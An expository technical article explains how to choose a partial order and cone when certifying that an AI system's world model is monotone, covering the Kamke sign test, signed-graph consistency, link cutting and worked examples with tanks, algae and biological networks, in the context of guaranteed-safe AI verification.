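# Choosing the partial order and cone when certifying that a world model is monotone

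## Orders, cones and monotone world models

In the branch of AI safety that seeks mathematical proofs, a world model is a mathematical description of how the state of an AI system's environment changes. The model is monotone if it preserves an ordering of its states, meaning that a state that starts above another stays above it at all later times. Mathematicians and theoretical biologists used this property well before anyone proposed it for AI, because it makes the solutions of some difficult equations easier to bound. It is useful in a safety proof because one simulated trajectory, started from a sufficiently bad state, gives an upper bound on the harm that can follow from every state below it. But a model is monotone only with respect to a particular ordering, which someone has to choose, usually by choosing a geometric object called a cone.

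### Guaranteed-safe AI

The framework for such proofs comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model predicts how a given output of the AI would affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence that others can check, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues object to relying on tests alone because testers miss things. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its public release.

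Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, since the modellers may have no grounds for picking a single distribution. In the simplest case, which is the best one for learning the theory, the set contains one distribution with all its weight on one outcome, so the current state and action determine the next state. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate those effects. A monotone bound fits that request well because it replaces many possible trajectories with one that is at least as bad as any of them.

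Harm also needs a definition. The paper sketches one from causal modelling, in which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have brought about a better outcome. Monotone bounds use a cruder harm function $h$ that gives each state a number, with larger numbers for worse states. The specification then requires $h$ to stay at or below a limit $c$.

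Everything proved this way holds relative to the model, and no choice of ordering can correct an inaccurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, this lower bound is about 37%.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024, with £59m in backing according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement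 on this less likely than before. She reports that £18m once meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models has gone to general tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple, who ran the programme before her, had explained the move in a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. He said that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would arrive anyway.

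The first applications are in cybersecurity, with eight projects sharing £22m. ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls a physical process. That matters here because monotone models arise most naturally in physical processes with flows and stocks. Ammann still lists energy, transport and water operations as later targets, but the programme ends in late 2027. Interest in verification extends beyond this British programme. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the research priorities that came out of a conference of more than 100 participants.

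### Cones and the orders they induce

Suppose two numbers describe the state, so each state is a point in the plane. A cone $K$ is a closed convex set of directions that contains every non-negative multiple of its members. One example is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The cone induces an order, called the K-order, in which $x$ is below $y$, written $x \preceq y$, when the step from $x$ to $y$ is a direction in the cone, that is, when $y - x \in K$. The states above $x$ fill the wedge when its tip is moved to $x$, and the states below $x$ fill that same wedge rotated half a turn about its tip.

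The rules for cones make this relation behave like an order. Every state is below itself, because the zero vector is in $K$. If $x \preceq y$ and $y \preceq z$, then $z - x = (z - y) + (y - x)$ is a sum of two members of $K$, so $x \preceq z$. If $K$ contains no full line, two different states cannot each be below the other. A proper cone contains no full line and has a non-empty interior, which in the plane means the wedge has not collapsed to a single ray. Angeli and Sontag, who extended the theory to systems with inputs and outputs in *Monotone Control Systems*, remark there that they never use the no-line condition.

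The most familiar cone is the quarter-plane of directions $(a, b)$ with $a \ge 0$ and $b \ge 0$. It gives the componentwise order, in which $x$ is below $y$ when neither coordinate of $x$ is larger than the same coordinate of $y$. For example, $(2, 1)$ is below $(3, 1)$, but $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ are incomparable. Neither is below the other, because each is larger in one coordinate. Reversing the order on some coordinates gives the other orthant orders, which Angeli and Sontag say are often more natural in applications.

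A cone need not line up with the axes. Let $W$ be the set of directions $(a, b)$ with $b \ge 0$ and $a + b \ge 0$, which form a 135-degree wedge from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 1)$. In its order, $x$ is below $y$ when the second coordinate of $x$ and the sum of its coordinates are both no larger than those of $y$. Now $(3, 1)$ is below $(1, 3)$, since the step between them is $(-2, 2)$, which has a positive second entry and sums to zero. $W$ leaves a quarter of all directions incomparable, compared with half for the quarter-plane.

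An antichain is a set of states that are pairwise incomparable. Under the componentwise order, points on a line that slopes downward to the right, such as $(0, 4)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$, form an antichain because moving along the line increases one coordinate and decreases the other.

A lower-closed set contains every state below any of its members. For the componentwise order on non-negative states, a rectangle with one corner at the origin is lower-closed, and so is a staircase-shaped union of such rectangles. The staircase's outer corners form an antichain and determine its shape. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this property on finite grids of states, where the maximal elements of a lower-closed set determine the whole set.

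The dual cone $K^*$ is the set of vectors $p$ whose inner product with every element of $K$ is non-negative. If $p$ is read as a list of weights, it is in $K^*$ when the weighted sum $p \cdot x$ never falls as the state $x$ moves upward in the order. The dual of a wedge consists of the directions that make an angle of at most 90 degrees with both its edges, so the quarter-plane is its own dual. For $W$, the two edges give the conditions $p_1 \ge 0$ and $p_2 - p_1 \ge 0$, which define a narrower wedge of 45 degrees between $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. This dual contains the weights for the second coordinate alone, $(0, 1)$, and for the total, $(1, 1)$, but not those for the first coordinate alone, $(1, 0)$. Widening a cone shrinks its dual, a trade-off that recurs whenever someone has to match an order to a harm.

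### When a model is monotone

Write $\phi(t, x)$ for the state that the model reaches at time $t$ from the starting state $x$. In continuous time, following Angeli and Sontag, the model is monotone for the K-order if

$$x \preceq y \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(t, x) \preceq \phi(t, y) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

A model that moves in discrete steps, with a map $F$ from each state to its successor, is monotone if $x \preceq y$ implies $F(x) \preceq F(y)$ for all states $x$ and $y$. Checking one step is enough, because applying the condition repeatedly shows that the order is preserved over any number of steps.

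An AI system acts on its environment, so the model also has inputs. Angeli and Sontag put an order on the inputs and require that a higher initial state, together with inputs that are higher at every moment, lead to a higher state at every later time. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) gives the discrete-time version, $x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))$, where $u$ is the control, $d$ is a disturbance from outside, and $f$ must preserve the order in all three arguments. An upper bound on the state must therefore use inputs at least as high as any that the AI or the outside world might supply.

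Where the AI chooses its actions in response to the state, one can instead combine its policy with the model and check whether the combined system is monotone. Even a sensible policy can make it non-monotone. For example, a tank's controller might, as a safety feature, release 3 metres of fluid in a single step when the level is 5 metres or above, and leave the level unchanged otherwise. A tank that starts at 5 metres then drops to 2, while one that starts at 4 stays at 4, so the tank that started lower ends up fuller.

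### The comparison result

Let $h$ be a harm function that never falls along $K$, which is to say that $x \preceq y$ implies $h(x) \le h(y)$. Angeli and Sontag impose the same condition on the outputs of their systems. Let the model be monotone for the K-order. Then for every state $x$ below a state $y$,

$$h(\phi(t, x)) \le h(\phi(t, y)) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

The proof takes three lines.

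1. By assumption, $x \preceq y$.
2. The model preserves the order, so $\phi(t, x) \preceq \phi(t, y)$.
3. The harm function never falls along $K$, so $h(\phi(t, x)) \le h(\phi(t, y))$.

The state $y$ is the bounding state. The inequality holds at each moment, so it also holds for the peak harm and for the total harm over any period. If $h$ stays at or below the limit $c$ along the trajectory from $y$, it also does so along the trajectory from every state below $y$.

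The argument works for any order, because it doesn't use continuity, linearity or any property of cones. Cones help in the earlier step of checking that the model preserves the order, because they turn that check into a question about derivatives that one can often answer without solving the equations.

### Two tanks

Join two identical tanks by a pipe at the bottom, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the depths of fluid in metres. Fluid runs from the fuller tank to the emptier one at a rate proportional to the difference in depth. Measuring time in hours and setting the constant to 1,

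$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The sum of the depths never changes, and their difference shrinks by the factor $e^{-2t}$. Solving for each depth gives

$$x_1(t) = a\,x_1(0) + b\,x_2(0), \qquad x_2(t) = b\,x_1(0) + a\,x_2(0),$$

with $a = (1 + e^{-2t})/2$ and $b = (1 - e^{-2t})/2$. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is ever negative. Raising either starting depth therefore cannot lower either later depth, and the model is monotone for the componentwise order.

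Suppose people work beside the second tank, whose wall is 4 metres high, so the harm function is $h(x) = x_2$ and the limit is 4. The trajectory from the bounding state $(6, 2)$ has $x_2(t) = 4 - 2e^{-2t}$, which rises from 2 towards 4 without reaching it. By the comparison result, the second tank never overflows if the first tank starts with at most 6 metres and the second with at most 2. From $(5, 1)$, for instance, the depth in the second tank is $3 - 2e^{-2t}$, which is always 1 metre lower than from the bounding state.

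The start $(9, 1)$ is incomparable with the bounding state $(6, 2)$, so that state's bound does not cover it, even though it has less in the second tank and looks safer to anyone watching only that tank. Its second tank follows $5 - 4e^{-2t}$, which reaches the top of the wall when $e^{-2t} = 1/4$, after about 42 minutes.

The wider cone $W$ also works for these tanks. Let $(v_1, v_2)$ be the difference between two starting states. The total $v_1 + v_2$ stays constant, and the second entry becomes $b v_1 + a v_2 = b(v_1 + v_2) + e^{-2t} v_2$, so if both the total and the second entry start non-negative, they remain so. The model therefore preserves the order of $W$, and with the same bounding state, $(6, 2)$, the guarantee now covers every start with at most 2 metres in the second tank and at most 8 in total. This adds starts such as $(7, 1)$, whose second tank follows $4 - 3e^{-2t}$. If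 the people move to the first tank, however, $W$ cannot bound the harm there, because $(7, 1)$ is below $(6, 2)$ under $W$ but starts with the greater depth in that tank. The componentwise order can still bound it.

### What the saving costs

Without monotonicity, the brute-force way to check a limit on harm is to simulate from many starting states. With 100 values for each variable, two variables require 10,000 runs and ten require $100^{10} = 10^{20}$, and the grid would still leave the states between its points unchecked. The comparison result needs only one run to cover every state below the bounding state, provided that the numerical error of that run is also bounded. If the states of concern form a staircase instead of a rectangle, one run from each outer corner is enough.

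The contrast somewhat overstates the advantage of monotonicity, because serious verifiers do not enumerate states. Ammann mentions several kinds of certificate that avoid enumeration, including barrier functions, which separate off the unsafe region. For a complicated system, the hard part is finding such a certificate. With a monotone model, the hard part is instead finding a suitable order and proving that the model preserves it. Control theorists evidently think this is often a good trade, and *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) is a recent example of their work on monotone systems. The connection with AI verification is older than the guaranteed-safe programme. The references of *Safety Control of Monotone Systems with Bounded Uncertainties* (2016) list 2016 work on specifications for monotone systems that Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, wrote with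 Kim and Arcak.

Checking the bounding state can replace checking every state of concern only when the dynamics preserve the order, harm never decreases as states move up the order, and the states of concern all lie below the bounding state.

Preserving the order is a strong requirement on the dynamics. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* lists biology, traffic flow and microgrids among the areas that supply examples, but ordinary models can also fail the requirement. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, points to opposing influences in the textbook epidemic model, where more susceptible people lead to more infections, and more infections reduce the number of susceptible people. If two cities have equally many susceptible people but one has more infectious people, that city is higher in the componentwise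 order. A moment later it has fewer susceptible people but still more infectious people, so the two are incomparable. Reversing the order on the number of susceptible people does not help, because their effect on infections then breaks the order, as a test on the signs of the model's partial derivatives confirms. Sontag adds that monotonicity rules out some patterns of response, so experimenters can use short-term data to reject whole classes of monotone models. This is some help to a safety case, because observations can refute the assumption of monotonicity.

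Even when the dynamics are monotone, the harm function may not respect the order. If the second tank holds coolant and the danger is that it runs low, harm falls as the state rises, so the trajectory from $(6, 2)$ gives no upper bound on harm. For a smooth harm function to respect the order, its gradient must lie in the dual cone. The starting state must also be below the bounding state. The start $(9, 1)$ was not, and it broke the wall's limit even though the model was monotone and the harm function respected the order.

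Any one of these demands is easy to satisfy alone. If the cone contains only the zero vector, every model preserves the resulting order and every harm function respects it, but no state is below any other, so the simulated trajectory bounds only itself. If the cone is the whole plane, every model still preserves the order and every state is below every other, but only constant harm functions respect the order. Knowing that a world model is monotone therefore tells us very little unless we also know the cone.

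## Orthant orders: the sign test and changes of sign

A model with $n$ variables has $2^n$ orthant orders, because each coordinate can be ordered in either direction. They are a natural place to start looking for an order that the dynamics preserve. The signs of the model's partial derivatives are enough to test any of them, and there is a quick way to find one that works or prove that none does.

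### The Kamke condition

Let the model be $\dot{x} = F(x)$, and describe an orthant order by a list of signs $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with $s_i = 1$ if coordinate $i$ counts upward and $s_i = -1$ if it counts downward. Then $x \preceq y$ means that $s_i x_i \le s_i y_i$ for every $i$. The test is known as the Kamke condition. As given by DasGupta, Enciso and colleagues, in *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems*, the model is monotone for this order if and only if, at every state,

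$$s_i s_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

So two coordinates must never suppress each other if they are ordered in the same direction, or promote each other if they are ordered in opposite directions. The derivatives in the condition are the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian.

To see why the condition suffices, take the componentwise order and two trajectories, with $x(t)$ starting below $y(t)$. The order can fail only if some coordinate $x_i$ overtakes $y_i$. When $x_i = y_i$, every other coordinate of $x$ is still no larger than its counterpart in $y$. Since $F_i$ never falls when another coordinate rises, $F_i(x) \le F_i(y)$. So $x_i$ is rising no faster than $y_i$ and seems unable to overtake it.

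DasGupta and colleagues admit that this argument is not quite accurate. One gap is that the two rates might be equal at the meeting. To close it, we add a small constant $\varepsilon > 0$ to every rate of change in the upper trajectory. Its coordinate then rises strictly faster at any meeting, so the order holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Solutions depend continuously on the equations, so the order still holds as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, which recovers the original model.

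The condition is also necessary. Suppose $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$ is negative at some state, with $i \ne j$. If one trajectory starts there and another starts from the same state with a slightly higher $x_j$, both start with the same $x_i$, but a moment later the trajectory that started with the higher $x_j$ has the lower $x_i$.

A variable's effect on itself does not affect the sign test, because the argument compares rates only when $x_i = y_i$. *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)* (Sontag, 2018) illustrates this with a protein that decays according to $\dot{p} = -p$. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $p$ is $-1$, but $p(t) = e^{-t}p(0)$, so a larger initial amount stays larger.

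The signs must be right along the whole straight line from $x$ to $y$, because the step from derivatives to $F_i(x) \le F_i(y)$ adds up small changes along that line. Angeli and Sontag therefore require the region where the signs are checked to be order-convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its states that are ordered. Any convex set qualifies, including a box. Two separate operating ranges may not, and checking the signs inside each range would then not establish the inequality for a pair of states with one in each.

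### The wrong corner

Suppose two strains of algae compete for nutrients in a reservoir and only the first is toxic. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts by which the strains exceed their normal levels, so a negative value means a strain is below normal. In a simple model of mutual suppression,

$$\dot{x}_1 = -2x_1 - x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 - 2x_2,$$

or $\dot{x} = Ax$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

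Both off-diagonal entries are $-1$, so the model fails the Kamke condition for the componentwise order. With $s = (1, -1)$, the product $s_1 s_2 \times (-1)$ is $1$, so the model satisfies the condition for the order "first up, second down". In this order, $x$ is below $y$ when $x$ has no more of the toxic strain than $y$ and no less of the harmless one.

The equations are easy to solve, because the sum $x_1 + x_2$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-3t}$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ by the factor $e^{-t}$. Hence

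$$x_1(t) = a\,x_1(0) - b\,x_2(0), \qquad x_2(t) = -b\,x_1(0) + a\,x_2(0),$$

with $a = (e^{-t} + e^{-3t})/2$ and $b = (e^{-t} - e^{-3t})/2$. At $t = 0.5$, $a \approx 0.415$ and $b \approx 0.192$. Two starts that differ by $(0, 1)$ are ordered componentwise, but by $t = 0.5$ their difference is about $(-0.19, 0.41)$ and they have become incomparable.

Now suppose that each strain starts between 0 and 1 above normal, that the harm is $x_1$, and that $x_1$ must be at most 0.3 at $t = 0.5$. An engineer who assumes that more of everything is worse will simulate from the "all high" corner, $(1, 1)$. That run gives $x_1(0.5) = a - b = e^{-1.5} \approx 0.223$, which is within the limit. But the largest value from any start in the box is $a \approx 0.415$, from $(1, 0)$, where there is no excess of the harmless strain to suppress the toxic one. This exceeds the limit, so a certificate based on the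 $(1, 1)$ run would be false.

The corner $(1, 0)$ is the highest state of the box in the order that the model preserves, so one run from there gives an upper bound for every start in the box. A run from $(1, 1)$ bounds only the starts with $x_2 = 1$, because those are the only states of the box below $(1, 1)$ in that order. The error from starting at $(1, 1)$ also grows with time, since the true maximum is $(1 + e^{2t})/2$ times the value from $(1, 1)$, or about 1.9 times at $t = 0.5$ and about 28 times at $t = 2$. A more accurate simulation would not help, because the run from $(1, 1)$ already predicts correctly what happens from that start.

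### Models that move in steps

For a model $x(k+1) = F(x(k))$, the condition has to include the diagonal:

$$s_i s_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

This suffices on an order-convex region, because we can get the difference between two successors by multiplying each of these derivatives by a difference between the starting states and adding up the results along the line between those states. Because the two signs multiply to 1 when $i = j$, a negative diagonal entry rules out every orthant order.

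*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* gives this condition for the componentwise order and requires the same of the derivatives with respect to the control and the disturbance. A later remark in the paper mentions only the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, which would be too weak for its step-by-step models. Sontag's counterexample is the model $p(t+1) = -p(t)$, which has no off-diagonal entries but reverses the order of any two unequal states at every step.

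This stricter condition affects continuous-time models too, because a computer usually simulates them in steps. Euler's method, the simplest, replaces $\dot{x} = Ax$ by $x(k+1) = (I + \tau A)x(k)$, where $\tau$ is the step length. For the algae,

$$I + \tau A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 2\tau & -\tau \\ -\tau & 1 - 2\tau \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries have the right signs for the order "first up, second down" for any $\tau$, but the diagonal entries are non-negative only if $\tau \le 0.5$. With $\tau = 0.6$, two initial states that differ by $(1, 0)$ differ by $(-0.2, -0.6)$ after one step. The state that started higher in the order now has less of the toxic strain, which moves it down, and less of the harmless strain, which moves it up, so the two states are incomparable.

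This failure is easy to miss. Each step multiplies the simulated sum by $1 - 3\tau$ and the difference by $1 - \tau$, so the simulation still settles to zero, as it should, for any step size $\tau$ below $2/3$. When $\tau$ is between $1/2$ and $2/3$, the run looks stable even though the simulated model is no longer monotone.

Exact sampling does not cause this trouble. If the continuous model is monotone, so is the map that takes each state to the exact solution a fixed time later. The converse is false. Sontag's example of a non-monotone model that becomes monotone when sampled is the undamped oscillator $\dot{x} = y$, $\dot{y} = -x$, with a sampling interval of $\pi$ seconds. The interval should be $2\pi$ seconds. After $\pi$ seconds the exact solution has moved from $(x, y)$ to $(-x, -y)$, which reverses the componentwise order. After $2\pi$ seconds it is back where it started, so every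 order is preserved. This matters for safety proofs because a model can keep its states ordered at every sampling time and violate the order in between, when harm may peak.

### The signed graph and its loops

A large model has too many sign lists to try them all. With 300 variables there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$. We can instead represent the influences as a graph with one node for each variable. The graph has a link from $i$ to $j$ if $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$ is not zero everywhere. The link is positive or negative according to the sign of that derivative, which we assume for now never changes. The Kamke condition then requires positive links to join nodes with equal signs and negative links to join nodes with opposite signs.

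Under the loop criterion, some orthant order works exactly when the graph is sign-consistent. This means that every closed loop has an even number of negative links, where a loop can follow arrows in either direction. DasGupta and colleagues prove the criterion for continuous-time models.

If some list of signs works, each link from $i$ to $j$ has the sign $s_i s_j$. The product of the link signs around a loop contains each node's sign twice, once for the link on each side, so the product is $1$ and the number of negative links is even.

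Now suppose that every loop has an even number of negative links. In each connected part of the graph, pick a node and give it the sign $1$. Give every other node the product of the link signs along some path from the first node. Every path to a given node gives the same product, because any two of them together form a closed loop, whose product is $1$. If a link joins $i$ to $j$, extending a path to $i$ by that link gives a path to $j$, so $s_j$ is $s_i$ times the sign of the link, as the Kamke condition requires.

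In a step-by-step model, each variable with a nonzero diagonal entry also has a link to itself. A negative self-link is a loop with one negative link, so any one of them makes the model fail the test.

The second half of the proof is also an algorithm. It is a form of two-colouring, with "up" and "down" as the colours:

1. Pick an unmarked node and mark it up.
2. Follow every link that touches a marked node, ignoring the arrow. Give the node at the other end the same mark if the link is positive and the opposite mark if it is negative.
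3. If that node already has a different mark, stop. No orthant order works, and the links followed so far contain a loop that proves it.
4. When the marks stop spreading, go back to step 1 if any node is still unmarked.

The procedure looks at each link at most twice. If the graph is connected, there are at most two successful markings, as Sontag notes, and each is the reverse of the other. Reversing every sign turns the order upside down without changing which states are comparable. The dynamics of a connected model therefore allow at most one orthant order, up to this reversal, so one can't choose a different order to suit the harm function. If the graph has unconnected parts, one can choose the direction of each part separately.

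Al-Radhawi and Sontag (2020), in *Analysis of a reduced model of epithelial-mesenchymal fate determination in cancer metastasis*, apply the criterion to a circuit that helps cancer cells spread. It has two proteins, SNAIL and ZEB1, and two short RNA molecules that suppress them. If SNAIL is marked up, both RNAs must be marked down because SNAIL suppresses them, and ZEB1 must be marked up because SNAIL promotes it. The other links are all negative and each joins a protein to an RNA, so they agree with these marks. The model is therefore monotone, even though six of the seven links between different variables are negative.

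The epidemic model from the previous section fails just as quickly, because its two opposing influences form a loop with one negative link.

Al-Radhawi and Sontag's full cancer model has 24 variables and is not monotone, in part because SNAIL and its messenger RNA form a negative loop. They reduce it to four variables by assuming that the fast ones settle immediately. The theory that connects the two models describes where trajectories end up, but a safety bound needs more than that. Sontag gives a small example of the same kind, $\dot{x} = -x - y$ with $\varepsilon\dot{y} = -y + x$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, $y$ quickly approaches $x$, leaving $\dot{x} = -2x$, which is monotone because it has only one variable. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a start at $x = 0$, $y = -1$, the reduced model keeps $x$ at zero, while in the full model $x$ rises to about 0.009 before it decays. The error is small,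 but a proof based on the reduced model has to allow for it.

### Flipping coordinates

Instead of changing the order, one can change the variables. Set $z_i = s_i x_i$, which reverses the coordinates that count downward and leaves the others alone. The Jacobian entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is then multiplied by $s_i s_j$, so the Kamke condition for the chosen orthant becomes the condition for the componentwise order. Angeli and Sontag use this device to extend their results from the componentwise order to every other orthant order. For the algae, putting $z_2 = -x_2$ gives

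$$\dot{z}_1 = -2z_1 + z_2, \qquad \dot{z}_2 = z_1 - 2z_2,$$

and both off-diagonal entries are now positive. The box of starts becomes $0 \le z_1 \le 1$ and $-1 \le z_2 \le 0$, so its "all high" corner is $(1, 0)$, and the naive choice of corner is now correct.

Network researchers use other names for this idea. *Switching transformations for decentralized control of opinion patterns in signed networks* (2022) models agents that influence one another's opinions. It calls the flip "switching" and proves that the model is monotone for an orthant order exactly when switching can make every link positive. Graph theorists call such a graph structurally balanced, meaning that its nodes split into two classes with positive links inside each class and negative links between them. *Noise Tradeoffs, Stationary Information Flow, and Structural Balance in Unit-Birth Networks* (2026) restates the criterion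 in terms of structural balance.

A flip also changes the specification. If the harmless algae clog filters above a level $c$, the upper limit $x_2 \le c$ becomes the lower limit $z_2 \ge -c$, which has to be checked with the run from the lowest state of the box, $(0, 1)$. At $t = 0.5$ the second strain is at $0.415$ in that run, but at $-0.192$ in the run from the highest state, $(1, 0)$. An engineer who wants to cap both strains therefore needs both runs. The states that satisfy both caps form neither a lower-closed set, the kind of specification that *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* concentrates on, nor an upper-closed set, for which it says that analogous results hold. A cap on the toxic strain combined with a minimum for the harmless one would need only the run from $(1, 0)$.

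Inputs need signs as well. Angeli and Sontag give an example that can be pictured as material divided among three stages, with fractions $x_1$ in the first stage, $x_2$ in the last and the remainder in the middle. An input $u$ pushes material forward, and some material flows back. More material in either end stage leaves less in the middle to supply the other, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ suppress each other. Raising $u$ lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. The model is monotone when the order reverses $x_1$ and keeps the usual direction for $x_2$ and $u$. To bound the fraction in the last stage from above, one can run the model with the largest input, starting with the most material in the last stage and the least in the first.

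In a second paper, *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, Angeli and Sontag give each input and output its own node and show that the loop criterion still holds. This is convenient for a safety proof because the harm function can be one of the outputs. Each variable that affects harm gets a link to the harm node, with the sign of that effect. If the enlarged graph is sign-consistent, the dynamics preserve some orthant order and the harm function respects it. If the harm node came out "down", all the node signs have to be reversed first.

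The toxic strain alone passes this test. The total amount of algae, $x_1 + x_2$, does not, because positive links from both strains to the harm node and a negative link between the strains form a loop with one negative link. At $t = 0.5$ the total is $0.223$ starting from $(1, 0)$ and $0.446$ starting from $(1, 1)$, so the run from the highest state, $(1, 0)$, would miss half of the possible harm.

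### Influences that change sign

So far every influence has had a fixed sign. If $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$ is positive at some states and negative at others, no pair of signs $s_i$ and $s_j$ can satisfy the Kamke condition at all of them. Checking one state at a time can miss this, because each state's Jacobian might pass the loop test with its own list of signs. *The role of frustration in collective decision-making dynamical processes* (2021) makes explicit that a single list has to work at every state.

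One remedy is to restrict the region. The population model $x(t+1) = kx(t)(1 - x(t))$ has a single variable between 0 and 1. Its derivative, $k(1 - 2x)$, is positive below $0.5$ and negative above. If $0 \le k \le 2$, the successor of any state is at most $k/4 \le 0.5$, so trajectories that start between 0 and $0.5$ stay there, and the model is monotone on that interval. With $k = 3$, trajectories can leave the interval. The states $0.25$ and $0.5$ move to $0.5625$ and $0.75$, still in order, and then to about $0.738$ and $0.5625$, in reverse order. A restricted region is useful only if it is order-convex and one can prove that trajectories never leave it.

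Sontag describes another device, adding a variable. Suppose that protein A affects the production of protein B at a rate $k_2 a^2 - k_1 a$, where $a$ is the amount of A, so that A suppresses B when scarce and promotes it when plentiful. He suggests that such a mixed effect often comes from two mechanisms. For example, pairs of A molecules may join into a new substance C, which promotes B. Adding C to the model with amount $c$ gives the rate $k_2 c - k_1 a$, and every link now has a fixed sign. This makes the graph well defined, but it cannot make the model monotone, because A promotes C, C promotes B, and A suppresses B, which forms a loop with one negative link.

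A network may also be inconsistent as a whole but consistent under each set of conditions in which it operates. Sontag considers four nodes in which 1 promotes 2 and 3, 3 promotes 4, and 2 suppresses 4. The whole graph is inconsistent because the loop through all four nodes has one negative link. If the link from 1 to 2 is absent under conditions A and the link from 1 to 3 is absent under conditions B, the graph is sign-consistent under either, and he calls such a network consistent in a practical sense. This is not quite enough for a safety proof. The signs of the four nodes are $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ under A and $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ under B, and flipping every sign in one list does not give the other. The model therefore preserves different orders under A and B, so a comparison made under A may no longer hold if conditions change during the run.

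### Cutting links

A single inconsistent loop rules out every orthant order, and large models tend to have many. DasGupta and colleagues ask how few links they can remove to make the graph sign-consistent. Where a removed link carried the variable $x_i$ into the equation for $x_j$, they replace $x_i$ in that equation with an external input $u$. The resulting model is monotone with $u$ as an input, and setting $u = x_i$ restores the original.

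Their example is a model of testosterone in which the first variable promotes the second, the second promotes the third, and the third suppresses the first:

$$\dot{x}_1 = \frac{A}{K + x_3} - b_1x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = c_1x_1 - b_2x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = c_2x_2 - b_3x_3.$$

The loop has one negative link. If we replace $x_3$ in the first equation with $u$, the resulting system is monotone under the usual order on all three variables and the reversed order on $u$.

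This gives a crude safety bound. Since $x_3$ is never negative, $u = 0$ is at least as bad an input as any value $x_3$ can supply, so the resulting trajectory lies above the true one. The bound is loose: with all the constants equal to 1, the cut model with $u = 0$ settles at $(1, 1, 1)$, while the real one settles where $x = 1/(1 + x)$, with each variable at about $0.618$. Every cut link needs a bound on its signal, so it is better to cut few links. Bounding the signals from above and below together leads to paired bounds, which can be tighter.

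Checking whether a graph is sign-consistent is quick, but finding the fewest links to cut to make it consistent is hard. If all the links are negative, a link survives only when its ends have opposite signs, so the task is to split the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution arbitrarily close to the optimum.

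DasGupta and colleagues adapt the approximation method that Goemans and Williamson devised for MAX-CUT:

1. Give each node a unit vector in a high-dimensional space in place of a sign.
2. Choose the vectors so that positive links join vectors pointing in similar directions and negative links join vectors pointing in opposite directions, as far as possible. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite programme, which computers can solve efficiently.
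3. Cut the space with a random plane through the origin. Mark the nodes on one side up and those on the other side down.

The plane separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$. Comparing this probability with each link's contribution to the relaxed score shows that the expected number of consistent links is at least $0.87856$ times the maximum.

This guarantee applies to the number of links kept, so it limits the number cut less tightly than it might seem to. Suppose a graph has 852 links and the best solution keeps 800 of them and cuts 52. A solution that keeps 703 and cuts 149, nearly three times as many, would still satisfy the guarantee.

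In practice the method did better. A model of the genes that divide a fruit-fly embryo into segments has 13 nodes and 20 links, and the algorithm found markings that keep 17 of the links. To prove that this is optimal, DasGupta and colleagues identify three inconsistent loops that share no links. Each loop must lose at least one link, so at least three links must be removed. More than one marking keeps 17 links. One leaves two long feedback loops in the cut model, while another leaves a single short one, which makes the cut model easier to analyse.

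The second test was a map of the reactions that the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) triggers in human cells, with 330 molecules and 211 reactions. The graph has 852 links, not counting seven whose sign was ambiguous. The best of 100 runs kept 633 links and cut 219, about a quarter. Including the ambiguous links brings the number cut to 226. DasGupta and colleagues did not prove that 219 is optimal, but they found 196 inconsistent triangles, no two of which share a link. Any solution must therefore cut at least 196 links, so 219 is close to optimal. They also reduced the number of outside signals to 137 by using one signal for all the cut links that leave the same node.

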